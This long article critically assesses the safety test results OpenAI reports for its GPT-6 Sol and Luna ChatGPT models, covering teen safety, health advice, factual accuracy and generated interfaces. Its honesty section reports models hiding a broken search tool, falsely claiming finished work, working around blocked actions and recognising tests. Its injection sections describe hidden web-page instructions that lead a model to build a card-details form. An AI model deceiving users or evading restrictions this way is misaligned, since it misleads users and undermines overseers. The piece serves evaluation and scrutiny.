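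OpenAI could settle this by counting the failures in which a nickname was the only problem, or by correcting the grader and scoring all four models again. The explanation, as reported, includes neither a count nor new scores. Some nicknames also aren't harmless for a teenager. "Champ" is fine, but a 14-year-old who asks ChatGPT to say "babe" may be starting the sort of romantic roleplay that OpenAI trains its models to avoid. The user's request doesn't make it acceptable under OpenAI's rules.

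The third reply is that the results leave out an additional classifier that ChatGPT has for teenagers, a separate model that checks messages and can block them. If it works, teenagers see fewer bad answers than the scores imply, which is a good reason not to treat 23% or 27% as describing the product.

The classifier is a weaker answer to the regression. To bring the failures that reach teenagers back down to the August models' unfiltered rates, it would have to catch about 66% of Sol's failures on emotional reliance, 73% of Luna's, and 83% of Luna's failures on sexual content. Nobody can judge whether this is realistic unless OpenAI publishes the catch rate. Explicit sexual content is probably fairly easy to detect, but emotional reliance must be harder, since a sentence such as "I'm always here for you" can be kind in one conversation and harmful in another.

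If the same classifier was already running in August and catches the same share of failures from both generations, the ratio between their failure rates is still 2.9. For instance, if it catches 90% of failures, the ones it misses would make up 0.8% of August Sol's answers and 2.3% of October Sol's. The classifier can offset the regression only if it is new or catches a larger share of failures than before. Even then, it protects only teenagers whom ChatGPT recognises as teenagers.

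The most direct check is to test the whole product with its safeguards on, as outside testers did for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

OpenAI gives no specific explanation for several regressions. The nickname problem can't explain Luna's worse score on sexual content for teenagers, and the classifier only limits the consequences. For adults, OpenAI's only response to both models' lower self-harm scores, and to Luna's lower scores on gore and sexual content, is a general statement that violations were borderline. In August, OpenAI described an additional system-level measure to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, which may reduce the effect of Luna's lower score on sexual content. A proper explanation would be most valuable for the self-harm scores, because a borderline answer can do real damage to a user who is at risk.

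### Later updates

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna system card for an update of 29 October 2026. It is unclear from the title whether the update was to the Luna in Chat or the separate one in Work and Codex. If it was to the one in Chat, the scores above are for a model that Free and Go users had for only about three weeks, and they may not apply to Luna after that date.

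OpenAI has continued these tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and again has sections on difficult prompts, users under 18 and images. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A better emotional-reliance score for one of these models would show that OpenAI can fix the problem within the same generation, but it would help ChatGPT's teenage users only once OpenAI put that model, or the same fix, into Chat. OpenAI also changes its graders and prompts, so the comparison would be reliable only if it scored the October models again alongside the new one.

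## OpenAI's simulated attacks and long conversations

In OpenAI's August 2026 tests on self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the model it replaced when writing a single answer to a difficult prompt. But in long conversations with a simulated user, its share of acceptable answers fell from 0.967 to 0.901. Long conversations can thus expose problems that single-answer tests miss. OpenAI also uses them to test resistance to jailbreaks, where the October models have a better record than on sensitive personal content.

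### Why more exchanges find more failures

In a longer conversation, unlike a single-prompt test, the model's answers affect the rest of the conversation. A user who gets a slightly too accommodating answer may ask for a little more, and each request can look like a small step from the last. A harmful purpose may also become clear only over several messages.

In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, an automated attacker probes the model and adjusts based on its answers. A grader then judges whether any answer could meaningfully help someone do harm. The *attacker budget* is the number of attempts the attacker gets. Under OpenAI's scoring, a model facing a budget of 50 succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all 50 attempts.

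This makes small differences between models much easier to see. The table shows how often two hypothetical models would withstand every attempt if the attempts were independent.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Budget of 1 | Budget of 10 | Budget of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because several may exploit the same weakness, so actual scores would probably fall more slowly. But allowing many attempts is realistic in that a determined person can keep trying.

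It also makes the score more sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in 200, a perfectly safe model would fail about 22% of the time at a budget of 50. In August, OpenAI warned that results vary more at high budgets and called its jailbreak scores "directional rather than definitive".

### Resistance to jailbreaks

Bao reported that both October models had higher success rates than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attacker budget OpenAI tested. According to Implicator, they did slightly worse than their September counterparts, but the confidence intervals overlapped broadly.

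Free users had August Luna instead, but they probably got an improvement too, because OpenAI had found that both August models resisted jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors.

The improvement doesn't seem to come only from training on the test. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers but says the attackers in the multi-turn test were "held out and quite different" from those used in training. The October models inherited Astra's safety improvements, so some of its resistance to unfamiliar attacks probably carried over.

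OpenAI published more precise figures for the September models on a simpler test with a fixed set of hostile prompts. The scores below are the percentage of attacks each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | September GPT-6 Sol | September GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 (3.6 to 8.1) | 85.8 (81.8 to 88.9) | 73.8 (69.1 to 77.9) |
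| Biology, severe | 10.3 (7.4 to 13.5) | 81.3 (77.0 to 84.9) | 73.0 (68.3 to 77.2) |
| Moderate violence | 21.6 (17.6 to 25.7) | 89.5 (86.0 to 92.2) | 77.0 (72.5 to 81.0) |
| Severe violence | 48.3 (43.2 to 53.3) | 90.5 (87.1 to 93.1) | 89.3 (85.7 to 92.0) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 (53.9 to 64.1) | 79.8 (75.4 to 83.5) | 87.5 (83.8 to 90.5) |

The gains are very large, but the test exaggerates them. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was almost certain to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes the gains more convincing. OpenAI also cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

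As in the single-prompt tests, the scores leave out the classifiers that can block some jailbreaks in ChatGPT.

### What overlapping intervals mean

A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty in a score comes from testing a limited number of prompts. The scores for the September models are consistent with a set of about 400 prompts per subject, which gives intervals of roughly seven points in most cases. The intervals don't account for other problems, such as a biased grader or unrepresentative prompts.

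On cybersecurity, the intervals for September Sol and Luna don't overlap, so Luna's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On severe violence, the intervals overlap almost completely, and the 1.2-point gap could easily be luck. The real difference could still plausibly be about five points in Sol's favour or three in Luna's.

Intervals that overlap only a little are harder to interpret. If two models score 80% and 86% on 400 prompts each, their intervals run from about 76% to 84% and from about 83% to 89%. These overlap, but the difference between the scores is still statistically significant when tested directly.

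The October and September intervals overlap broadly, so the scores don't show that tuning GPT-6 for conversation weakened its resistance to jailbreaks, but they don't rule out a modest loss. The October models scored lower at several budgets, but this adds little evidence because OpenAI probably calculates those results from the same attacks.

In biology, too, September Sol scored higher than October Sol for safe answers to prompts about severe threats, at 0.998 compared with 0.980. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also differed between the two comparisons, at 0.943 and 0.954, so the conditions or the version tested had probably changed. A small loss since September still seems plausible.

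### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the user is usually the victim. If someone asks ChatGPT to compare hotels, for example, a web page it reads might contain hidden instructions to recommend a particular one. The instructions could also be in a file or in a message from a connected service, such as an email account.

OpenAI's August test covered connected services and used stronger versions of the attacks for search and for function calls, in which a model uses other software. August Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on connected services. By September, OpenAI had dropped these tests because recent models scored too high for the results to be useful.

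The newer tests use GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and distinguish two kinds of attack. In direct attacks, which OpenAI also calls instruction-hierarchy violations, users try to override instructions from OpenAI or a software developer. Bao gives the models' success rates as 99.99% for October Sol and 99.79% for October Luna. Astra had already scored 99.99%, leaving almost no room for improvement.

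Indirect attacks hide the instructions in third-party content, and here the October results are less impressive:

| Model | Indirect attacks resisted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported in September | 96.23% | 3.77% |
| October GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | 2.87% |
| October GPT-6 Luna | 95.80% | 4.20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 0.21% |

If the scores are comparable, October Sol let through about a quarter fewer attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol but roughly 14 times as many as Astra. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is rough because its score comes from an earlier card, and OpenAI doesn't specify which month's version it tested. October Luna scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, but the fair comparison would be with August Luna.

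Bao gives one average per model for indirect attacks. The average doesn't show whether web pages, connected services or files are the weakest point, which users would need to know to decide what they can safely connect.

An average per attack also understates what a persistent attacker can do. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, worked with OpenAI to run 1,810 selected prompt injections in coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios. OpenAI reports an estimated 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8.5% against Astra. These attacks differ from those in OpenAI's own test, and Gray Swan's test didn't include the October models. Still, the results are a good reason not to take 97% to mean the problem is nearly solved.

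The harm from a successful injection depends on what ChatGPT can do at the time. The result may be a misleading summary if ChatGPT is only summarising a page, but private information may be at risk if it can read the user's email. Intelligent UI also adds forms and links through which an attack might reach the user.

### Simulated users in distress

OpenAI has a model play the user in long conversations about mental health in general, emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and self-harm. The simulated users are meant to be realistic but difficult. In an invented example, a user might say they have stopped seeing friends because ChatGPT understands them better. The user's next message depends on whether the model being tested encourages them to call a friend or agrees that nobody else understands.

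The grader checks every answer the model gives, not only the last one, and the score is the share that comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI published these results in August:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | August GPT-5.6 Sol | August GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

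Both August models scored lower than the June model on all three subjects. For Sol, OpenAI considered only the drop on self-harm statistically significant. The share of unacceptable answers on that subject rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score had risen from 0.852 to 0.967 between its May and June updates, and August Sol lost more than half of that gain.

OpenAI replied that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments and that it would investigate the disparity. The online result is reassuring about ordinary use, but conversations about self-harm are a small share of traffic, so an experiment would have to be very large to detect a change in the most difficult ones.

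The score also doesn't measure how failures are distributed across conversations. If 9.9% of answers fail and the failures are spread evenly, about two-thirds of ten-answer conversations contain at least one. If the failures cluster, most conversations may be fine but a few may contain many failures, which could be worse for the people in those conversations. Counting a conversation as failed after one bad answer, as a jailbreak-style score does, would help distinguish these cases.

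A simulation with mostly explicit distress could also overstate a model's safety. Transluce, which tests AI models independently, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis. Its findings, published in August 2026, showed that newer models had become much better with users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

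The September models scored about the same as their GPT-5.6 counterparts in OpenAI's simulations, and OpenAI found no statistically significant differences. They did better than those counterparts on the single-prompt test of emotional reliance for teenagers, on which the October models later did much worse. This suggests the drop came with the October versions, not with GPT-6 in general.

OpenAI also ran the simulations on the October models, but Bao's account of the results doesn't include their scores. Those scores would help explain the lower scores on single prompts, which often follow a conversation that an earlier model handled badly. If the October models did well in the simulations, their main weakness might be correcting a conversation that had already gone wrong. If they did worse there too, they would also be more likely to let a conversation go wrong.

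### Preparedness levels and safeguards

Bao reported that OpenAI placed both October models at High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement. The August models had the same levels. These levels measure what a model could help someone do, not how safe it is, and a higher level requires OpenAI to provide stronger safeguards.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it could give novices meaningful help creating known severe threats. The next level, Critical, is for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. In cybersecurity, High covers models that remove obstacles to large-scale operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity.

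OpenAI appears to apply the High level cautiously. It treated the September versions of Sol and Luna as High in biology, although each passed only two of the four indicative thresholds. In cybersecurity, Luna's score on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, rose from 34.2% for the September version to 48.50% for the October version, while Sol's rose only from 66.3% to 68.85%. OpenAI gives Luna to free users, so this increase makes its safeguards more important, although Luna still scores well below Astra's 85.4%.

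According to Bao, the safeguards for the October models are the same as for GPT-5.6. OpenAI trains the models to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers as a further barrier, and monitors accounts for patterns of misuse. In its Astra card, OpenAI says it may review such accounts, apply stricter blocking to them, limit their access to advanced capabilities, or suspend them. Researchers who need sensitive help for legitimate work can apply for trusted access, which requires checks on who they are and, in biology, on what they plan to do.

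These measures are aimed at people who misuse ChatGPT to harm others. They do little to protect a user in distress or a teenager becoming too attached to the chatbot. Those users depend more on the model's own answers and on separate protections such as the classifier for teenagers.

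## OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, health advice and honesty

According to Implicator, the October models make fewer factual errors on nearly all of OpenAI's measures. This doesn't show how large the reduction is, and "nearly all" implies at least one exception. The subject of that exception matters, because a few more mistakes about drug doses would be much more serious than a few more about film release dates.

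The detailed results below are for the August and September models, so they are only indirect evidence about the October models. The under-18 scores for emotional reliance, for example, fell after September.

### How OpenAI counts factual errors

In August, OpenAI tested factual accuracy on three sets of prompts:

- ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, with identifying details removed
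- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

A language model with web access looked for errors in the answers. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims that were false and the share of answers with at least one false claim. Suppose ten answers make 20 claims each, and four of the 200 claims are false. The error rate per claim is 2%. The error rate per answer is 10% if all four errors are in one answer, and 40% if they are in four different answers.

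August Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. August Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets, including the fact-heavy questions. Free users therefore had more to gain from the October release, at least on everyday facts.

The October card's contents list has a heading for only one of these sets, the conversations that users had flagged. If OpenAI didn't repeat the medical, legal and financial questions, the October results could leave out an increase in errors on the subjects where errors do the most damage.

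For Astra and the September models, OpenAI measured whether the new answer in each flagged conversation contained any error, and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. If a user had complained about the wrong release year for an album, a model that corrected the year but named the wrong record label would fail the first measure and pass the second.

The September models made substantially fewer errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts and repeated flagged errors less often. The improvement was greatest at very low reasoning settings, which is encouraging for Chat because OpenAI says most use is at those settings.

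However, both measures can improve because answers get shorter. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 11 claims has a 20% chance. The share of answers with an error falls by 40%, although each claim is as likely to be false as before. A shorter answer may also avoid a flagged error by leaving out the subject.

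GPT-6 may make fewer false statements only because it says less. On one set of health questions, September Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Users still benefit from seeing fewer false statements, but to show that the model has become more accurate, OpenAI would need the error rate per claim, which it used in August.

### Whether web search gives better answers

OpenAI's accuracy claims go beyond web search. In its September launch post, OpenAI said that Sol and Luna carried over Astra's advances in "factuality", which also covers facts a model recalls from training.

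The test on flagged conversations doesn't isolate search either. An answer can be wrong because the model remembered something incorrectly, chose a poor web page or misread a good one. In its description of the August tests, OpenAI says the grader had web access but doesn't say whether the tested models did. The 44% figure covers only the wait before an answer begins.

None of these measurements supports a claim that ChatGPT has become better at searching. OpenAI could test this by giving both generations the same questions with search switched on, then checking whether the answers are up to date and supported by the pages they cite. Outside testers have done something similar with ChatGPT's answers about elections.

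### HealthBench and the effect of shorter answers

HealthBench is OpenAI's public test of answers to health questions. Each conversation comes with a list of criteria, such as telling the user which symptoms need urgent care. Doctors wrote the criteria, and a language model checks which ones the answer meets. HealthBench Hard uses especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria on which doctors agreed. HealthBench Professional covers questions clinicians ask in their work.

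A long answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Answers of 2,000 characters get no adjustment. On the main test, a model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that and gains the same amount for every 500 below.

The table gives adjusted scores out of 100. The columns marked "retest" show how GPT-5.6 scored when OpenAI compared it with the September models.

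| Test | August GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, retest | September GPT-6 Sol | August GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna, retest | September GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 55.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| Hard | 31.4 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| Professional | 54.0 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 44.1 | 55.7 | 60.8 |

How much September Luna improved depends on the baseline. On the Professional test, it scored 16.7 points higher than August Luna, but only 5.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna in the retest. On the main test and the Hard test, it did better than August Luna and worse than the retested model. OpenAI probably tested a different version of GPT-5.6, allowed it more reasoning, or both. The smaller gain is the better estimate of the change between generations, because OpenAI reported those scores side by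 side.

The same problem could make the October models look better or worse than they are, because the August scores are a fair baseline only if OpenAI ran both generations on the same setting. For example, an October Sol score of 60 on the Professional test would be a large improvement on August Sol's 54.0 if both models had used Instant, but some of that improvement would come from the setting if October Sol had used more reasoning.

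September Sol's lower scores on the main test and the Hard test came with much shorter answers. On the main test, its answers averaged 977 characters (roughly 160 words), compared with 1,764 (roughly 290 words) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on that test was 8.5 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's before the adjustment for length and 3.8 points lower after it.

Even the adjusted difference is uncertain. OpenAI noted that the September models' answers were shorter than those it had used to work out the adjustment, so the 6.1 points that September Sol gained for brevity are an extrapolation. I put more weight on the pattern across the tests. September Sol did slightly better on the criteria that doctors agreed on and worse on the broader lists, so it may have kept the most important advice and dropped useful detail.

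Whether shorter answers are good for users depends on the question. A parent who asks if a child's fever needs a doctor tonight may prefer a 160-word answer. Someone comparing two long-term treatments may miss a side effect that the longer answer would have mentioned, unless they think to ask about it.

OpenAI recommends the Professional test for measuring further progress because it thinks the original HealthBench is nearing the point where noise hides real differences between the best models. It also found that gains on the Professional test better predicted gains on its other internal tests. These reasons are sensible, but most people who ask ChatGPT about their health aren't clinicians. A model could get better at discussing drug interactions with a doctor without getting better at explaining them to a patient.

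OpenAI's correction of Astra's misconfigured HealthBench runs doesn't affect the comparisons above, because the table leaves Astra out. It would affect comparisons between the October models and Astra that used figures from before 22 September. Astra's corrected score on the Professional test is 64.7, about four points above September Sol and Luna.

### What MentalHealthBench adds

OpenAI published a newer test in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), two weeks before the October release. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. Its conversations cover everyday subjects such as stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. OpenAI argues that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and judged answers by broad criteria set in advance.

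The simulations with users in distress check whether an answer breaks OpenAI's rules. MentalHealthBench is also meant to assess whether the answer helps. A user might ask how to support a sister who lost her job and has stopped returning calls. A reply that only recommends professional help would break no rule but would give the user little idea of what to write to her. OpenAI says that such conversations require accuracy, practical judgement and respect for people's agency.

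The October card includes MentalHealthBench, which did not exist when the August card came out. A comparison with the August models is possible only if OpenAI tested them later. The benchmark is open, so outsiders can run it too. But published test questions can end up in a later model's training data, which would raise that model's score without making it more helpful.

The October models' lower scores on self-harm would also remain a concern even if the overall score were good. In a test that covers the full range of conversations, better answers about work stress can outweigh worse answers to people in danger. Separate results for emergencies would show whether this had happened.

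### Broken searches, blocked tasks and warnings

The October card also includes tests of honesty and obedience. In the one most relevant to Chat, the model gets a question that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is broken. The model fails if its final answer doesn't mention this. Without that disclosure, a user who asks whether trains are running today might get last month's timetable and assume that ChatGPT had checked.

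At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem 77.8% of the time. OpenAI reported that this was nearly 16 times September Sol's rate, which puts September Sol at about 5%. GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as September Luna. If GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's, September Luna would have failed to mention the problem in about a quarter of its answers.

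These rates probably overstate how often Chat users are misled after a search fails. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products give the model to prevent this kind of deception. Searches also presumably work far more often than they fail. But the test used maximum reasoning, and OpenAI's text gives no comparable figures for Instant, where the model has less time to notice that something went wrong.

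The October card also lists a test called Blocker Deception. The name suggests that it checks whether the model admits when something has prevented it from finishing a task. For example, if a user uploads a 90-page lease in Chat and the model can open only the first 40 pages, an honest model would tell the user that its summary covers only those pages.

The closest September result comes from a test of deception in coding, which looks for false claims that a model has finished work, run checks, used tools it can't access or kept working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports nearly eight times as often as September Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna more than three times as often as September Luna. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, so the ratios are more informative than the rates. Chat users can also get such false reports, for example if ChatGPT says it has checked a calculation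 when it hasn't.

Two further tests measure whether a model respects restrictions. In one, the model meets an obstacle in a simulated workplace, such as an "access denied" error, and should not look for a way around it. In the other, a second model, acting through a Codex feature called Auto-review, has just blocked a command from the model being tested. The tested model can stop or find a safer alternative, but it fails if it retries nearly the same command or exploits a gap in the controls.

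| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | September GPT-6 Sol | September GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken search: doesn't mention the problem | 77.8% | about 5%, from OpenAI's ratio | nearly 3 times lower than GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Warnings: tries to get around the restriction | 64%, on an earlier version of the test | modestly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol | much lower than GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Auto-review: tries to get around the refusal | 7.3% | no attempts | some attempts, none successful |

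September Sol's weakest result is on warnings. Even after a modest reduction from a rate like 64%, it would still work around the restriction in a large share of runs. OpenAI points out that most of these situations are low-stakes, and I think some of the failures are debatable. If a user asks for a summary of a paywalled article and the model finds the same facts in a free one, many people would call that helpful. It would be different if the model used a colleague's password to open a confidential file.

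The Auto-review test has little bearing on ordinary Chat, where users rarely ask the model to run commands on a computer. It matters more for Codex, which kept its existing models in October. The warnings test is partly relevant to Chat, which can search the web and read connected accounts but has fewer ways to cause harm than an agent doing office work.

OpenAI also replayed more than 50,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex to estimate how often models misbehave in real work. It flagged minor problems in 14.80% of September Sol's tasks, compared with 19.67% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of the largest decreases were in flags for ignored instructions, hidden uncertainty and deception, but flags for taking data out of its proper place increased. These tasks are more realistic than a deliberately broken search tool, though programming at OpenAI is very different from asking ChatGPT for health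 advice.

### What OpenAI's own grading can miss

All of these results depend on OpenAI's choice of questions, settings and graders, and small changes to these can make a large difference. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the broken-search test ten times as often as Astra. After slightly updating the test, it published failure rates of 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra, which makes Sol's rate nearly 49 times as high. Astra behaved well in both comparisons. When a failure rate is close to zero, a few answers can change the ratio greatly, so the "16 times" figure for September Sol is also less precise than it sounds.

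The graders can wrongly flag good answers or miss bad ones. If the true number of bad answers per 100 falls from 10 to 4, and the grader wrongly flags three good answers each time, the measured number falls from 13 to 7, so a real improvement of 60% looks like 46%. If the newer model's errors are harder to spot, the measured improvement can instead be larger than the real one. A grader trained on similar data to the model it is checking may also mark that model's false claims as true, although web access should help it catch some of them.

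Another difficulty is that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. In the replayed Codex tasks, September Sol's reasoning showed signs of this 4.76% of the time, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't seem to explain September Sol's improvement on those tasks, because it still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded the affected tasks. But Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

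OpenAI publishes results that count against it, including the September models' lower HealthBench scores, and it explained the problem with the length adjustment. I therefore see little reason to suspect that it invents or hides individual scores. The greater risks are that OpenAI measures what it already knows how to improve and that readers treat several related tests as independent confirmation.

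OpenAI kept using many of the same tests after October. The GPT-6.1 Terra addendum covers both health benchmarks, flagged conversations and warnings, and the GPT-6.2 card again includes Blocker Deception. Both documents are about later models, so a better score in either would not show that the October models were accurate or honest.

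## Safeguards for the charts, forms and tools that ChatGPT generates

OpenAI seems to have published very little about the safety of Intelligent UI. No heading in the October system card refers to generated interfaces, forms or code. Some of the tests it describes may have included answers with interactive elements, and OpenAI may have run other tests that it didn't describe. But anyone who wants to know whether a calculator in ChatGPT is reliable, or where the data entered in a form goes, has to infer most of the answer from the feature's design.

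### What OpenAI has disclosed

In its release notes for 7 October, OpenAI mentions tools that people can "use directly in the conversation". It doesn't explain what the model may ask for in a form, who receives the entries, or whether a generated tool can contact other websites. It also doesn't warn that a calculator might be wrong, although a day earlier it warned that transcripts of uploaded audio "may contain errors".

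The closest thing to a statement about data is a description of how checklists behave. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for organisations whose staff use the service, cites OpenAI's help article as saying that a checklist can survive a refresh of the chat but that its state doesn't carry over to other chats. ChatGPT must therefore store some of what people do in these tools. The data could be on the user's device or on OpenAI's servers, and the difference matters much more for a salary than for a shopping list.

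OpenAI probably did at least some security review before releasing such a feature, given how many people use ChatGPT. Liang (梁卡尔, 2026), in *聊天框的终结*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts its audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI may also have good reasons to keep some safeguards secret, because a detailed description of a filter helps people get around it. But if generated forms never ask for passwords, for instance, saying so would help users recognise a fake one.

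### How OpenAI trained and judged the interfaces

OpenAI trained GPT-6 to decide when an answer needs visuals and judged the model's interfaces on clarity, usefulness and completeness. It has acknowledged that the model's design judgement still needs work.

These are sensible design criteria, but they aren't safety tests and can conflict with safety. A budget planner with fields for salary, debts and the names of dependants is more complete than one with a field only for monthly spending, but it also collects more personal information. A forecast shown as one large number is clearer than one shown as a range, but the range usually reflects the uncertainty better.

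Asking people which interface they prefer has a similar weakness. They typically try two interfaces for the same request and pick the better one. This works well for finding a confusing menu but less well for finding a wrong formula, because someone who needs a calculator usually doesn't already know the right answer.

### Calculators that look more reliable than they are

Digital Matters warns that the tools "look finished and official" and advises staff to check the maths before a result goes into a budget or a board memo. This is good advice, because the model may have written a tool seconds earlier for one user, but a working slider makes it look tested.

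A calculator can also mislead even when its arithmetic is correct. OpenAI's examples for Intelligent UI include a retirement savings calculator. If a user enters $300 a month for 30 years with a return of 5% a year, compounded monthly, the total comes to about $250,000. But if prices rise by 2.5% a year, that money will buy only what about $119,000 buys today. A calculator that leaves out inflation would make the user's retirement look much more comfortable than it would be.

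A calculator may hide its assumption about inflation in the formula, where the user can keep moving the sliders without seeing it, whereas a text answer might mention inflation right after giving the result.

Errors in tools are also harder for a developer to find. A text answer is the same each time someone reads it, but a tool with five controls, each with ten positions, has 100,000 possible combinations. A grader that looks only at the opening display checks only one of them. It could miss, for example, that a tax calculator is right for most incomes but wrong above a certain threshold.

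OpenAI's published tests of factual accuracy count false claims in answers, so they may miss errors that appear only after a user changes an input. To catch these, a tester would have to use the tool, preferably with inputs for which the right result is known. For instance, with the return set to zero, the retirement calculator should show exactly $108,000, the amount the user paid in. Users can run this check in a few seconds, and it would catch some broken formulas, but it would not show that the calculator leaves out inflation.

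### Forms and personal data

A form can lead people to disclose more than they would in conversation. Someone who asks how to divide an inheritance between three siblings could get a good answer without naming anyone. If the model produces a form with boxes for each sibling's name, date of birth and share, many people will fill in all of them because they assume every box is required.

It also matters when the data leaves the device. In ordinary Chat, users can delete a sentence before they press send. A form could also wait until the user presses send, or it could calculate everything on the device and send nothing, or send each entry as the user types it. OpenAI's release notes don't specify which of these applies.

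Some of ChatGPT's forms come from other companies. On 29 September, OpenAI announced that plugins, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, could include their own interactive panels and forms, but would still require the relevant account connections and workspace permissions. A user could see a form from an airline and one generated by the model in the same conversation. If the two look similar, a label naming the recipient of the user's information would be a simple and useful safeguard.

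Locked chats, which OpenAI began to introduce on 20 October, hide a conversation from the regular history and search. But locking a chat doesn't change the settings for retention or for use in improving models, so it doesn't remove what the user typed into a form.

### Layouts that steer a choice

Deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, uses an interface to push people towards something they might not otherwise choose. Common examples include pre-ticked boxes and a bright "accept" button beside a pale "decline". A model could reproduce these designs without being told to deceive, since it has probably learned from many web pages that contain them.

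A user might ask ChatGPT to compare three phone contracts that suit them equally well. If the model puts one in a larger box and labels it "best choice", it makes a recommendation that the facts don't support. The contract details in all three boxes could still be accurate, so checking them wouldn't reveal the problem.

Biased layouts could affect what people spend, because people also shop in ChatGPT. Since 1 October, for example, OpenAI's listings for clothes and accessories have had a "Try on" button. There is no evidence that OpenAI uses Intelligent UI to steer purchases.

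A tester could check fairly easily whether the model favors an option because of its position. The tester would ask the model to compare three equally good options 300 times, shuffling their order each time, and count how often it highlights the first one. By chance alone, this should happen about 100 times, and a count below 84 or above 116 would occur only about one time in 20. If the count were 150, position would clearly be influencing which option the model highlights. The same method could test the influence of brand names or prices.

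### Harm that a text check could miss

An interface can also split a message between text and visuals. If a 15-year-old asks for help with healthier eating, for example, the text might recommend regular meals and a talk with a doctor while the chart next to it shows a target weight that falls week by week to a dangerous level. A safety check that covers only the text would approve this answer.

OpenAI's image tests cover pictures that users send, not charts that the model produces itself, which would need a separate test.

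Interactive tools raise a further problem because users can keep working with them after the model has finished its answer. In a text conversation, the model processes every new message, so it can respond with concern if the same teenager types in a very low target weight. A calorie calculator might just return a number, and neither the model nor a classifier would receive the entry unless ChatGPT sent it back for checking. Limits on the inputs would help, but the model would have to include them when it builds the tool.

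This could matter more than how good the first answer is. OpenAI's simulations of people in distress check every reply in a long conversation but wouldn't detect harm that happens between replies.

### Hidden instructions that become a form

An attacker might use prompt injection to influence the interface as well as the text. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of car insurance, and one of the web pages the model reads contains a hidden instruction to add a form for card details "to lock in the price". The request might seem odd as a sentence in a chat, but it could look like an official step if it appeared as a neat form in ChatGPT's own style.

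The tests measure how often the model follows hidden instructions (October Sol resisted about 97% of indirect attacks), but not how many users would trust a form generated from those instructions. People also have legitimate reasons to give ChatGPT financial information. On 2 October, OpenAI began extending its Finances feature, which connects to users' financial accounts, to Free and Go users in the United States. Someone who has already connected a bank account may be less suspicious of a request for a card number.

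Liang similarly warns businesses about unauthorised access, leaks of sensitive data and prompt injection. Liang's main point is that generating an interface is different from carrying out a task. A mistake in an unconnected form affects only what appears on the screen, but the same mistake can place an order if the form is connected to a company's ordering system.

### What the design could prevent

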